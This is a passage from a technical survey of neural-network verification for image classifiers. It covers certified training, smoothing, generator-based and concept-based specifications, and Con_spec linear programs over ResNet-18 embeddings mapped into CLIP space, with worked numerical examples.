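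The three approaches differ in the following ways:

| | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | new training | new architecture and training | existing or retrained network, sometimes with a denoiser |
| Usual distance | per-pixel | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Guarantee | deterministic | deterministic | high probability |
| Applies to | the trained network | the trained network | the majority vote |
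| Cost of a prediction | one pass | one pass | hundreds of passes or more |
| Cost of a certificate | from two passes to many minutes | one pass | often 10,000 to 100,000 passes |

The last two rows can determine which method suits a camera that must classify 30 images per second. A Lipschitz network can certify every frame. A smoothed classifier that uses 100,000 copies per frame would need three million passes per second, although a system could certify a few images in advance and use fewer votes during operation.

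Smoothing is the only one of the three that can leave the weights of a ResNet already in use unchanged. Without a denoiser, however, the vote may give the wrong class for many unaltered images, because the network was not trained to handle the noise.

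## Properties about image content instead of pixels, 2020 to 2026

Certified training, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing deal with small changes to the pixel values of one image. Many requirements for real systems concern what the image shows, for instance that a car must brake when there is a stop sign ahead. A pixel box around one photograph of a stop sign does not contain a photograph of the same sign taken from two meters further left.

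Enlarging the box doesn't solve this. If two pictures show the same street, one with a stop sign on the left and the other with it on the right, the smallest box containing both lets every pixel vary between its values in the two pictures. The box therefore also contains a picture of the street with no sign. A correct classifier should not report a stop sign there, so the property would be false even for a perfect network.

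Xie, Kersting and Neider pointed out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that a pixel description would have to capture the position, shape and color of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could write such a description could program a detector directly, without machine learning. Researchers have therefore used trained models to help state properties about image content. A proof is then meaningful only to the extent that the trained model represents that content correctly. In most of these methods, the verifier still has to compute bounds for the whole classifier.

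### A generator in front of the classifier

A generator is a network $G$ that turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. If we place it in front of a classifier $f$, a verifier can treat the two as one longer network and try to prove that $f(G(z))$ is correct for every $z$ in a box of latent values.

In a simple example, a bright bar moves from one pixel of a two-pixel camera to the other. The generator computes $G(z) = (1 - z,\; z)$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier reports a bar if the two pixel values add up to more than 0.5. They add up to 1 in every generated image, so the classifier always reports a bar and the property holds. The smallest pixel box that contains both end positions also contains the black image $(0, 0)$, where the property fails because the classifier reports no bar.

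VNN-COMP has several benchmarks of this kind. In one, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that an MNIST classifier still recognizes it for every latent value in a given range. The combined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 weights. Their effective input has 792 values, presumably the original digit's 784 fixed pixels and eight latent variables.

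Another benchmark has only five inputs, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. A generator draws a camera image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels from these inputs, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that this estimate stays close to the input distance. These networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights. The discriminator was trained alongside the generator, so a proof shows that the two agree, but both could still be wrong about how a vehicle at that distance looks.

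A third benchmark feeds a generator's output to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of the generator's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, so the property refers to quantities an engineer can measure.

The MetaRoom benchmark describes changes of viewpoint without a generator. It projects a detailed 3D scan of a room onto the camera image and records the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. The verifier receives these ranges as an ordinary pixel box, which doesn't show which pixel values occur together. This missing information may be one reason the camera movements are so small, for example 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees.

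Having few inputs helps a verifier that splits the input box instead of the neurons. Cutting each of five latent ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 smaller boxes, while doing the same to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives $10^{3072}$. But the verifier has to bound the outputs of both the generator and the classifier for each box, and a generator that produces realistic images is itself a large network.

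In 2023, Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured this effect on a classifier for 128 × 128 images of faces with about 72,000 ReLUs. They converted pairs of images that differ in head pose to latent vectors. A decoder, which works like a generator, turned each point on the path between the two vectors back into an image, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same along the whole path. The table shows the results for 100 such questions with each of three decoders. The image error (FID) is a standard measure of how much the decoder's images differ from real ones, and lower is better.

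| Decoder | Neurons to bound | Image error | Proven | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86,000 | 264 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Deeper | about 100,000 | 223 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 type | 475,000 | 124 | 0 | 21 | 79 |

No proofs succeeded with the decoder that produced the most realistic pictures. An earlier study, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), proved 23.8% of similar properties for a network with 64,000 neurons and used probabilistic guarantees to go beyond that.

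A poor decoder is easier to bound, but it can make a proof misleading. If the decoder generates every face without glasses, the verifier may report that glasses don't affect the classifier, even though the set it checked contained no images with glasses.

### A trained network as part of the property

Xie and colleagues use a second network to recognize the situation in which a rule applies. Suppose $f$ controls the car and $g$ detects stop signs. The braking rule becomes

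$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{yes, then } f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

They call $g$ a specification network, and their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language lets users write such rules about several networks. To check the rule, the verifier searches for an image $x$ for which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs something other than "decelerate". Because both networks receive the same $x$, the verifier combines their equations into one problem. The input dimension stays the same, but the verifier must handle the unstable neurons of $g$ as well as those of $f$.

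The rule also applies to every possible image, including random noise. A user can exclude most of the noise with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Autoencoders usually reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so the rule can be limited to images $x$ that the autoencoder reproduces closely. In tests on handwritten digits, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show look like noise without this condition and more like digits with it.

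The experiments consisted of 2,200 queries to a modified version of Marabou. The networks had at most 105 hidden neurons each, and the traffic sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels. The queries tested three properties: that the classifier agrees with a detector for one class, that it is confident on familiar images, and that two networks compute nearly the same function. For digits, Marabou found a counterexample in every query except one, which timed out. For traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network and refuted the other two.

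Those proofs show less than they seem to. Xie and colleagues believe that the detectors never recognized their sign at such a low resolution. If $g$ never outputs "yes", the rule is true whatever $f$ does. A user can catch this by first using the verifier to search for an image that $g$ accepts, but this check can miss subtler errors. For example, if $g$ misses stop signs partly covered by snow, the proof doesn't cover how the car reacts to them.

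Xie and colleagues recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

Until version 2.0, released in 2026, the competition's standard format for properties could not express rules about more than one network. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can, so it should now be possible to write the braking rule for any tool that supports it. The verifier must still bound both networks.

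### Leaving out the early layers

Hanspal and Lomuscio found a way to avoid bounding most of the classifier. They divide it into early layers $F$, which turn an image into a feature vector, and a task head $T$, which turns the features into class scores. Then they attach a small invertible network $E$ to the features. An image $x$ has the latent vector $z = E(F(x))$, and because $E$ is invertible, the verifier can recover the features from $z$ and compute the scores as

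$$T\big(E^{-1}(z)\big).$$

The verifier only has to bound this expression over a set of latent vectors. For example, suppose there is one feature $u$, with $E(u) = 2u + 1$, and two photographs of the same sign have features 1 and 3. Their latent values are 3 and 7. The inverse of $E$ maps the range from 3 to 7 back to features between 1 and 3. If the head's margin is $u - 0.5$, it is at least 0.5 for all of these features, which proves the property.

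A decoder is still needed to train $E$ and to turn counterexamples into pictures, but it is not part of the proof, so it can be as large as its designers like.

For the face classifier in the table, this left between 64 and 648 neurons to bound, depending on where the network was divided. The verifier proved 95 or 96 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to the others. Proofs took 0.4 to 1.9 seconds on average. The method also worked on ResNet-18 classifiers for traffic signs and for computer-generated pictures of objects, both at 64 × 64 pixels. For these, the verifier proved 92 to 96 properties out of 100, in less than five seconds each on average. It had to bound at most about 1,500 neurons, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has about 188,000 ReLUs at this image size.

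These numbers are far better than those for whole networks, partly because the properties are narrow. Each property covers only the path between two latent vectors, and a real photograph of the sign at an intermediate angle will rarely lie exactly on that path. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far such images were from the path and found mostly small distances, but the guarantee does not cover images even slightly off it.

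They also tried boxes around a latent vector, which have width in every direction. With 32 latent variables, the largest radius at which they could prove anything was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of the attempts at that radius succeeded. Changing a single variable worked much better when they had trained it to represent one kind of change, such as a rotation. For many images, the verifier could then prove robustness over almost the variable's entire range.

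A more basic limitation is that the classifier's early layers help define the set of inputs. If $F$ gives a tilted stop sign the features of a different sign, its latent vector may fall far outside the set, and the proof will not reveal the mistake. Hanspal and Lomuscio respond that any method based on latent vectors needs an encoder, and that $F$ and $E$ together serve as one. That is true, but an independent encoder would not share the classifier's mistakes.

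Some latent vectors do not correspond to a real image, so some counterexamples are spurious. For faces, only 34% of the decoded counterexamples also changed the complete classifier's prediction. A short gradient search starting from the remaining ones raised this share to 100%. For traffic signs, the search raised it from 85% to 92%.

Existing networks may not suit the method without retraining. The last layers of a classifier often discard information about pose because it doesn't help identify the class. $E$ can't reconstruct the pose if it comes too late, but placing it earlier gives the verifier more layers to bound. The language Con_spec, which Mangal and colleagues introduced in 2024, also describes properties of internal features, but takes its concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

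### From sentences to pixel regions

The most recent approach, *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026), translates a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" into an ordinary pixel query for one photograph. It leaves both the network and the verifier unchanged.

A language model first extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude". Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, then draws a rectangle around the beak. After the user approves it, a program writes a query in which only the pixels inside the rectangle may change. The user has to repeat the detection for every photograph because the beak is in a different place each time.

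Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on a dataset of 200 bird species, for which they had a ResNet-18 with 74.6% accuracy. They judged the results by hand. The language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of the sentences and the right operation in 95% to 98%. The best single setting found the object in the picture in only 55% of cases, while at least one of the four settings found it in 83%. Someone has to choose the right rectangle to reach the higher figure, so the approval step is essential.

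If the rectangle also covers part of the head, the property is stronger than the sentence, and the verifier may find a counterexample that has little to do with the beak. If the rectangle misses the tip of the beak, the property is weaker than the sentence, and a proof does not establish what the user asked for.

Whether verification is needed also depends on what "occluded" means. If it means painting the rectangle black, there is only one image to check, and running the network once is enough. Verification is needed when the covered pixels can take many values, because the beak could be behind a leaf, a twig or another bird.

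A small rectangle saves memory in the early layers, as do the VGG-16 properties that change only a few pixels. A 20 × 20 pixel rectangle in a 224 × 224 image can affect at most about 1.3% of the neurons after the first convolution of a ResNet-18, but it can affect every neuron by the last residual blocks. Its pixels may also vary over their full range, not just by one or two brightness steps, so the bounds on the affected neurons start out very wide.

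Elboher and colleagues illustrate the complete process with a counterexample for a picture of a flower, but they do not report how many properties a verifier could prove for the ResNet-18. Their translation makes it easier to specify a property, but proving it is as hard as for any other pixel query on the same network.

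## Checking concept properties of a ResNet-18 with linear programs, 2024

A verifier can check a rule about concepts rather than pixels, such as "anything the network calls a truck shows wheels more strongly than ears", only if "more strongly" is defined numerically. Mangal and colleagues used CLIP to define it and stated the whole rule in terms of the ResNet-18's embedding. The check then involves only the affine head and becomes a linear program.

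### Images and captions in one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They compared vectors by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} ,$$

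where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts and computes the similarity of all $N^2$ pairings. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the others. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step computes over a billion similarities.

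The trained model can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying a photograph without having seen labeled examples of the classes. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the photograph. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million images ResNet-50 was trained on.

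The same comparison works for captions about concepts. Mangal and colleagues inserted each concept into about 70 templates to produce captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Different wordings give slightly different vectors, so they averaged the vectors of all the captions for a concept. The direction of the average represents the concept, and the cosine between this direction and an image's vector measures how strongly the image shows it. Finding these directions doesn't require images labeled with concepts.

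A single strength is hard to interpret, because there is no natural value above which wheels count as present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given concept and reported failure rates of 40% to 50%. Mangal and colleagues avoid a threshold by comparing two concepts on the same image, but the comparison still depends on how CLIP represents both concepts.

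### From ResNet embeddings to CLIP embeddings

The ResNet-18 was trained without captions. Its embeddings happen to be the same length as CLIP's, but the individual numbers have different meanings. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) found that an affine map can often translate one model's embeddings into another's.

To fit such a map, a program computes two vectors for every training image $x$, the ResNet embedding $w$ and the CLIP embedding $g$. It then chooses a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ that minimize the average of

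$$\| Mw + d - g \|^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression, carried out once for each of CLIP's 512 coordinates.

An affine map can only reweight and add the numbers it receives. It also keeps every constraint linear, which helps with verification. A more flexible map would fit better, but it could change the content of the embedding. For example, a deep network placed between the two models might learn to recognize ears by itself, and the concept scores would then partly describe that network.

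Moayeri and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-50 and attributes such as "wheels" and "hairy". When they scored images using the mapped embeddings, an image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Most of the models they tried were hardly better than chance at recognizing digits, which they found unsurprising because telling digits apart helps little with ImageNet.

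On test images, the map that Mangal and colleagues fitted for their ResNet-18 has an $R^2$ of 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The remaining variation can affect classification. In one of their examples, the ResNet classifies a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but it also answers "ship" when given the mapped ResNet embedding instead. The map may have been accurate in this case, since the ResNet's encoder had perhaps already lost what distinguishes the plane from a ship.

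### The language Con_spec

Con_spec has two basic statements about an image $x$. The first, $\text{predict}(c)$, is true if the classifier assigns $x$ to class $c$. The second is the strength predicate, such as wheels > ears. With $w$ as the ResNet embedding of $x$ and $q$ as the average caption vector of a concept, it is true if

$$\cos(Mw + d,\; q_{\text{wheels}}) > \cos(Mw + d,\; q_{\text{ears}}) .$$

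Users can combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or", and therefore also write implications. The property

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

rules out images that the network calls trucks although ears are at least as strong as wheels. Mangal and colleagues regard such a property as a formal explanation, a check that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons. It is weaker than that phrase suggests, because the head could ignore the wheels direction completely and the property might still hold.

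The language also has an abbreviation, hasCon, for the claim that an image contains a concept. In its basic form, hasCon(wheels) requires wheels to be stronger than every other concept. An image could then never contain both wheels and metal, since each would have to be stronger than the other. The comparison therefore usually includes only concepts that are irrelevant to the image. A developer can then require that an image with metal and wheels but no ears be classified as a truck or a car.

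### Why the encoder drops out

Theorem 1 of the paper lets a verifier check embeddings instead of the images in a set $B$. If $\text{enc}(B)$ is the set of embeddings that the encoder produces for images in $B$, then

$$\text{the property holds for the network on } B \iff \text{it holds for the head on } \text{enc}(B) .$$

The class prediction depends on an image only through its embedding, and so does every concept strength, because it is defined using the mapped ResNet embedding. Two images with the same embedding therefore satisfy the same basic statements, and the same combinations of those statements with "not", "and" and "or". Since $\text{enc}(B)$ contains exactly the embeddings of the images in $B$, checking a property on $\text{enc}(B)$ is equivalent to checking it on $B$.

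The affine map is essential because, if the definition of "wheels > ears" used CLIP's own image encoder, the verifier would have to analyze two large encoders that receive the same pixels. The theorem doesn't require the map to be accurate. An inaccurate map changes what "wheels > ears" means, but the equivalence still holds for the changed meaning.

The verifier still needs a description of $\text{enc}(B)$, and computing one from a set of images would again require bounding the encoder. Mangal and colleagues instead choose a box, which they call a focus region, directly in embedding space. This choice does not establish how the box relates to real images.

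### The linear program

To check "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears", the solver searches the focus region for a counterexample, an embedding $w$ that the head classifies as a truck while ears are stronger than wheels. Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the limits of the box for feature $i$, and let $z$ be the mapped embedding. The first three groups of constraints are

$$l_i \le w_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$
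$$(A_{\text{truck}} - A_k) \cdot w + (b_{\text{truck}} - b_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k,$$
$$z = Mw + d .$$

They keep $w$ in the box, make "truck" the highest score and translate the embedding for CLIP. All of them are linear.

The comparison of concepts does not look linear, because it contains the length of $z$:

$$\frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\|z\|\,\|q_{\text{ears}}\|} > \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\|z\|\,\|q_{\text{wheels}}\|} .$$

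But $\|z\|$ is positive and appears on both sides, so it cancels. The lengths of the two concept vectors are fixed numbers, which a program can compute in advance. Writing $\hat q$ for a concept vector divided by its length, we get

$$z \cdot (\hat q_{\text{ears}} - \hat q_{\text{wheels}}) > 0 ,$$

which is linear in $z$ and therefore in $w$. A statement about one concept, for example that the strength of wheels is at least 0.25, would still contain $\|z\|$ and could not go into a linear program.

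Mangal and colleagues maximize the left-hand side and call the maximum $\varepsilon$, the violation. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solver has found a counterexample. If it is negative, the property holds, meaning that wheels are stronger than ears at every embedding in the box that the head classifies as a truck.

After substituting $Mw + d$ for $z$, the program has only 512 unknowns, each with its own range, and nine inequalities for the other classes. Without those nine inequalities, it would not even need a solver. Suppose that the violation is $a \cdot w + k$, and that the box has center $m$ and half-widths $r_i$. Its maximum over the box is then

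$$a \cdot m + k + \sum_i |a_i|\, r_i .$$

This is the same formula that gives the smallest margin of an affine network over a pixel box, with the sign reversed.

The sign of $\varepsilon$ is reliable, but its size depends on the length of $z$. Because the program drops the factor $\|z\|$, $\varepsilon$ equals the difference between the two cosines multiplied by $\|z\|$. A violation of 0.3 means a cosine difference of 0.3 if $\|z\| = 1$, but only 0.03 if $\|z\| = 10$.

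More complicated properties can require several linear programs. To refute the claim that an image must be a truck or a car, the solver has to find an embedding for which one of the other eight classes scores highest, which makes eight cases. If the property also requires that the image doesn't contain ears, and the definition compares ears with ten concepts, any of the ten may be at least as strong as ears, which makes 80 cases in all. An integer program can combine these cases. Their number depends on how complicated the property is rather than on the number of ReLUs in the encoder. Mangal and colleagues also describe properties that lead from concepts to classes but give no results for them.

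### A case with two features

Suppose that an embedding has only two features, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that the classifier distinguishes trucks from cats. The truck score is $2w_1$ and the cat score is $2w_2$. The map to CLIP space leaves the embedding unchanged, and the concept vectors, both of length 1, are

$$q_{\text{wheels}} = (1,\; 0), \qquad q_{\text{ears}} = (0.6,\; 0.8) .$$

The network predicts "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$, ignoring ties. The violation is

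$$(0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2) - w_1 = 0.8\,w_2 - 0.4\,w_1 .$$

In the first case, both features range from 0 to 1. The violation is largest at $(0, 1)$, where it is 0.8, but the network classifies that embedding as a cat. Among the embeddings it classifies as trucks, the largest violation is 0.4, at $(1, 1)$. The two classes tie there, but at $(1, 0.99)$ the truck score is strictly higher and the violation is still 0.392, so the property is false on this box.

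Now restrict the box to $w_1$ between 0.8 and 1 and $w_2$ between 0 and 0.3. The largest violation occurs at $(0.8, 0.3)$ and is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.08 .$$

The result is negative, so the property holds for every embedding in the smaller box. This calculation is also the complete proof, and another program could check it with two multiplications and a subtraction.

The larger box fails because the head and the concepts divide the plane along different lines. The network switches from "truck" to "cat" at $w_2 = w_1$, but ears become stronger than wheels at $w_2 = w_1 / 2$. Every embedding between these lines is a counterexample, so a proof can succeed only if the box avoids that region. The smaller box avoids it because $w_2$ is always below $w_1 / 2$ there.

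With 512 features, the class boundaries and the concept boundary are flat surfaces instead of lines. The class boundaries come from training the head on class labels, while the concept boundary comes from CLIP's captions and the fitted map. There is no reason to expect them to match exactly, so counterexamples near the class boundaries are likely even in a good classifier.

### Ten classes and 522 predicates

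The experiment uses RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues hired workers to mark which of 18 attributes each photograph shows. On check images with known answers, 81% of the attributes the workers marked were correct, and the workers found 84% of the attributes present.

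The 18 attributes serve as the concepts. Mangal and colleagues call a concept relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training images carry the label. They then pair every relevant concept with every irrelevant one. For "truck", six relevant and twelve irrelevant concepts give 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings and metallic > tail. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, list the relevant concepts, and the last column follows from their number:

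| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, colored-eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long-snout, floppy-ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Equine | long-snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
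| Deer | long-snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |

The total is 522. The labels are needed only to produce this list, which a domain expert could write by hand instead. The quality of the list limits what a proof can explain. For frogs, every property states that the image looks more wet than something else.

The ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet in the standard way, and then only its head was retrained on RIVAL10. It classifies 96.73% of the 5,000 test images correctly, while CLIP reaches 98.79% with captions alone. The ResNet's accuracy may be inflated because some RIVAL10 test images also appear in ImageNet's training data.

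Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often the predicates held on test images of the right class. For trucks, most predicates held on a large share of the images, both with CLIP's own embeddings and with the ResNet's mapped embeddings. The main exceptions involved the concept "text". These also failed with CLIP's own embeddings, so the ResNet and the map can't be the only cause.

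The study tried to prove only predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training images. In a parallel experiment on CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. The solver then checks whether the remaining predicates also hold for the other embeddings in the box. Because predicates that the network often violates were excluded, the results don't show how many of the 522 it satisfies.

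### Three ways to draw a focus region

All the focus regions for the ResNet are boxes around the embeddings of a group of images. For each of the 512 features, the box extends from the smallest to the largest value in the group. Mangal and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the images:

- All images that the network assigns to the class.
- Only the images of the class that it classifies correctly.
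- Smaller groups in which the same pattern of neurons accompanies the prediction. An earlier method for finding such patterns produced 11 groups for trucks and 10 for cars, each with its own box.

The last option allows for a network that recognizes different trucks in different ways. Wheels might stand out in one group of images and a rectangular shape in another, although the method uses only neurons and is given no information about concepts.

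They solved the linear programs with SCIP, a standard optimization program, on an ordinary processor. Each took at most a few seconds.

### Violations shrink with the boxes

The published results cover trucks and cars. Violations were lower for the box around correctly classified images than for the box around all images assigned to the class, and lower still for the groups with shared neuron patterns. Mangal and colleagues attribute the first difference to the network being more likely to satisfy the properties where its prediction is correct.

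However, geometry alone would produce the same order. The correctly classified images are a subset of all images assigned to the class, so their box lies inside the box for the full set, and a function's maximum over the inner box can't be higher than its maximum over the outer one. Removing images at random would also lower the violations or leave them unchanged. Separating the two explanations would require comparing boxes of similar size around correct and incorrect predictions.

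Among the truck properties, rectangular > patterned had the lowest violation in the two larger boxes, and wheels > colored-eyes had a high one. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the first property is likely to hold when the network predicts "truck" and that the second is less likely to. But the linear program measures the largest violation at any embedding in the box, not how often the property fails. A property could fail badly in one remote corner and hold nearly everywhere else, or fail slightly in half of the box. Estimating how likely a property is to hold would require sampling embeddings or counting real images.

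In two of the 11 truck boxes and one of the 10 car boxes, the violation was zero for every property. Each of these boxes contained a single input, so its lower and upper limits were the same for all 512 features, and running the network once would show as much as a proof. In the two-feature case, a property that holds has a negative violation, so the published measure presumably has a minimum of zero. The other boxes differed in which properties they satisfied.

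The results were worse for CLIP, where the boxes extend from the mean embedding of a class by a multiple $\gamma$ of each feature's standard deviation. The solver found a counterexample for every property, even at the smallest setting, $\gamma = 0.25$. Violations were around 0.3 there and grew to about 6 at $\gamma = 2$.

If we ignore the class constraints, the largest violation grows linearly with $\gamma$, because every half-width $r_i$ is proportional to $\gamma$. A line through the two values above reaches about $-0.5$ at $\gamma = 0$, so a typical property probably holds at the center of the box. It fails over the whole box because all 512 features can move in the least favorable direction at once. On this rough estimate, a proof would need $\gamma$ to be about 0.2 or less.

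Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the properties hold only in small regions and compare their proofs to local robustness proofs. They attribute many of the violations to noise, which they describe as embeddings in the box that don't correspond to a meaningful image. The experiment therefore shows that the check is fast on a normally trained ResNet, but it doesn't show that such a network satisfies useful concept properties over a whole class.

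### Later work with the same map

The follow-up by Hu and colleagues, who include most of the original researchers, uses the same ResNet-18 and map but does not attempt proofs. They count how often each predicate holds for groups of test images and use the map to locate errors. If CLIP classifies a photograph correctly but fails when given the mapped ResNet embedding, they attribute the mistake to the encoder. If CLIP still gives the right class, the embedding was apparently good enough, and they attribute the mistake to the head.

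The ResNet misclassified 163 test images, 145 of which CLIP classified correctly. Of these 145 errors, 61 appeared to come from the encoder and 84 from the head. Hu and colleagues tested the method by damaging the network. When they randomized weights in parts of the encoder, the method correctly attributed most errors to the encoder, 4,271 compared with 405 to the head. But when they damaged only one residual block in the encoder, it attributed 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. The split between 61 and 84 errors in the undamaged network is therefore uncertain.

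They also tried to detect mistakes during operation by comparing an image's pattern of predicates with typical patterns for correct and incorrect predictions. This uses only the map and the stored concept vectors, so it takes much less computation than running CLIP. The method detected between 50% and 100% of misclassified images in individual classes, but the overall rate in the same table is only 16%. The test set contained about 40 misclassified images, too few for a reliable estimate per class. *CAFD* (2026) also uses a map from a network's embeddings to CLIP space to look for faults.

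A newer method, presented in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the head uses a concept by removing concepts from an embedding and running the head again. It searches for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes it. In the paper's examples, "harbour" can be enough for the class "ship" and "forest" for "deer", so the prediction can depend on the background. A strength predicate would not reveal this, because a deer in a forest can satisfy ears > wheels whether or not the head relies on ears.

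Checking every combination of concepts would take exponentially many runs of the head. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run per set by assuming that if a set of concepts reproduces the original prediction, restoring a removed concept never changes that prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it. Their explanations start from individual images, whereas a linear program covers every embedding in a box.

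Canizales and colleagues also changed how they measure concept strength. They subtract one average from CLIP's image vectors and another from its text vectors before comparing them, because the two kinds of vector occupy separate parts of the space. This can reverse a strength predicate. With the concept vectors from the two-feature case, wheels are stronger than ears at $(1, 0.4)$. If the average image embedding is $(0.5, 0)$, subtracting it gives $(0.5, 0.4)$, where ears are stronger. Mangal and colleagues did not subtract averages in 2024, so some of their predicates might reverse under the newer definition. The problem would still be a linear program, because subtracting a fixed vector only changes $d$.

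## What a proof in embedding space says about images

The linear programs for trucks and cars cover every embedding in a box, but a developer wants to know about photographs. Applying the results to photographs requires assumptions that the solver does not check.

### When a proof carries over

Let $B$ be a set of images and $R$ the box that the solver searches. Theorem 1 of Mangal and colleagues requires the exact set of embeddings, $\text{enc}(B)$. A proof for $R$ carries over to the images if

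$$\text{enc}(B) \subseteq R ,$$

because a property that holds everywhere in the box also holds at the embeddings inside it. A violation doesn't carry over in the same way. It refutes the property for $B$ only if some image in $B$ actually has that embedding.

The two-feature case shows how a false alarm arises. The network predicts "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$, and ears are stronger than wheels when the violation, $0.8\,w_2 - 0.4\,w_1$, is positive. Suppose a series of truck photographs differs only in a quantity $t$ between 0.4 and 1, and the encoder outputs $(t,\; 0.3t)$. The violation is $0.24t - 0.4t = -0.16t$, so wheels are stronger than ears in every photograph. The smallest box around these embeddings lets $w_1$ range from 0.4 to 1 and $w_2$ from 0.12 to 0.3. At its corner $(0.4,\; 0.3)$ the network still predicts "truck", but the violation is 0.08. The solver reports a counterexample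 although no photograph in the series has this embedding.

With 512 features the problem is much worse. A linear program over a box always has a worst case at a vertex of the feasible region, where at least 512 of the constraints hold with equality. Only nine constraints come from the other classes, so at least 503 features sit exactly at the lowest or highest value seen in any image of the group. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class. If that many images define a box and no two share an extreme value, the box's 1,024 limits average about one for every two images, so a real image would typically reach one limit or none.

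The class constraints do little to exclude such points. The ten class scores depend on at most ten directions in the 512-dimensional embedding space, so an embedding can move in at least 502 others without changing any score. *SING* (2026) presents a tool for examining these directions with a vision-language model and shows that they can carry information about colors, textures and backgrounds. The solver can use these directions to strengthen "ears" while the network still predicts "truck".

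Mangal and colleagues attribute many of their violations to such embeddings but see no exact way to exclude them. They found that requiring a property to hold for all possible inputs is too strong, because most inputs are noise, and nobody knows how to describe the realistic ones mathematically. They therefore use boxes in embedding space as an approximation. To check the boxes for CLIP, they had an image generator draw pictures from the average embedding of a class, and the pictures for "car" had recognizable car features. This is evidence that the center of the box corresponds to recognizable images, but the counterexamples are at its edges. A gradient search for an image whose embedding is near each counterexample, like the one Hanspal and Lomuscio ran for faces, would help distinguish real violations from spurious ones.

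### Better-fitting regions

Researchers who verify language classifiers have the same difficulty with sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) compares several shapes around embedded sentences: small balls, boxes, rotated boxes and the convex hull, which is the smallest convex set containing all the points. Small balls can be easy to verify yet contain no new sentences of the same class.

A rotated box would remove the false alarm in the two-feature case, since it can follow the line on which the embeddings lie. It would also fit into the linear program with some extra constraints. The convex hull fits the embeddings even more closely, but proving a strength predicate there is pointless. The violation is a linear function, so its maximum over the hull occurs at the embedding of one of the original photographs. Evaluating the predicate on each photograph therefore gives the same answer as a proof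 over the whole hull.

### How many new photographs a box covers

A box drawn around known images may leave out the next one. Mangal and colleagues give no figure for this, but a rough estimate is possible. Take $n$ images that define a box and one new image from the same source. The new image is equally likely to hold any rank on a given feature, so the chance that it falls below the minimum or above the maximum is at most

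$$\frac{2}{n+1} .$$

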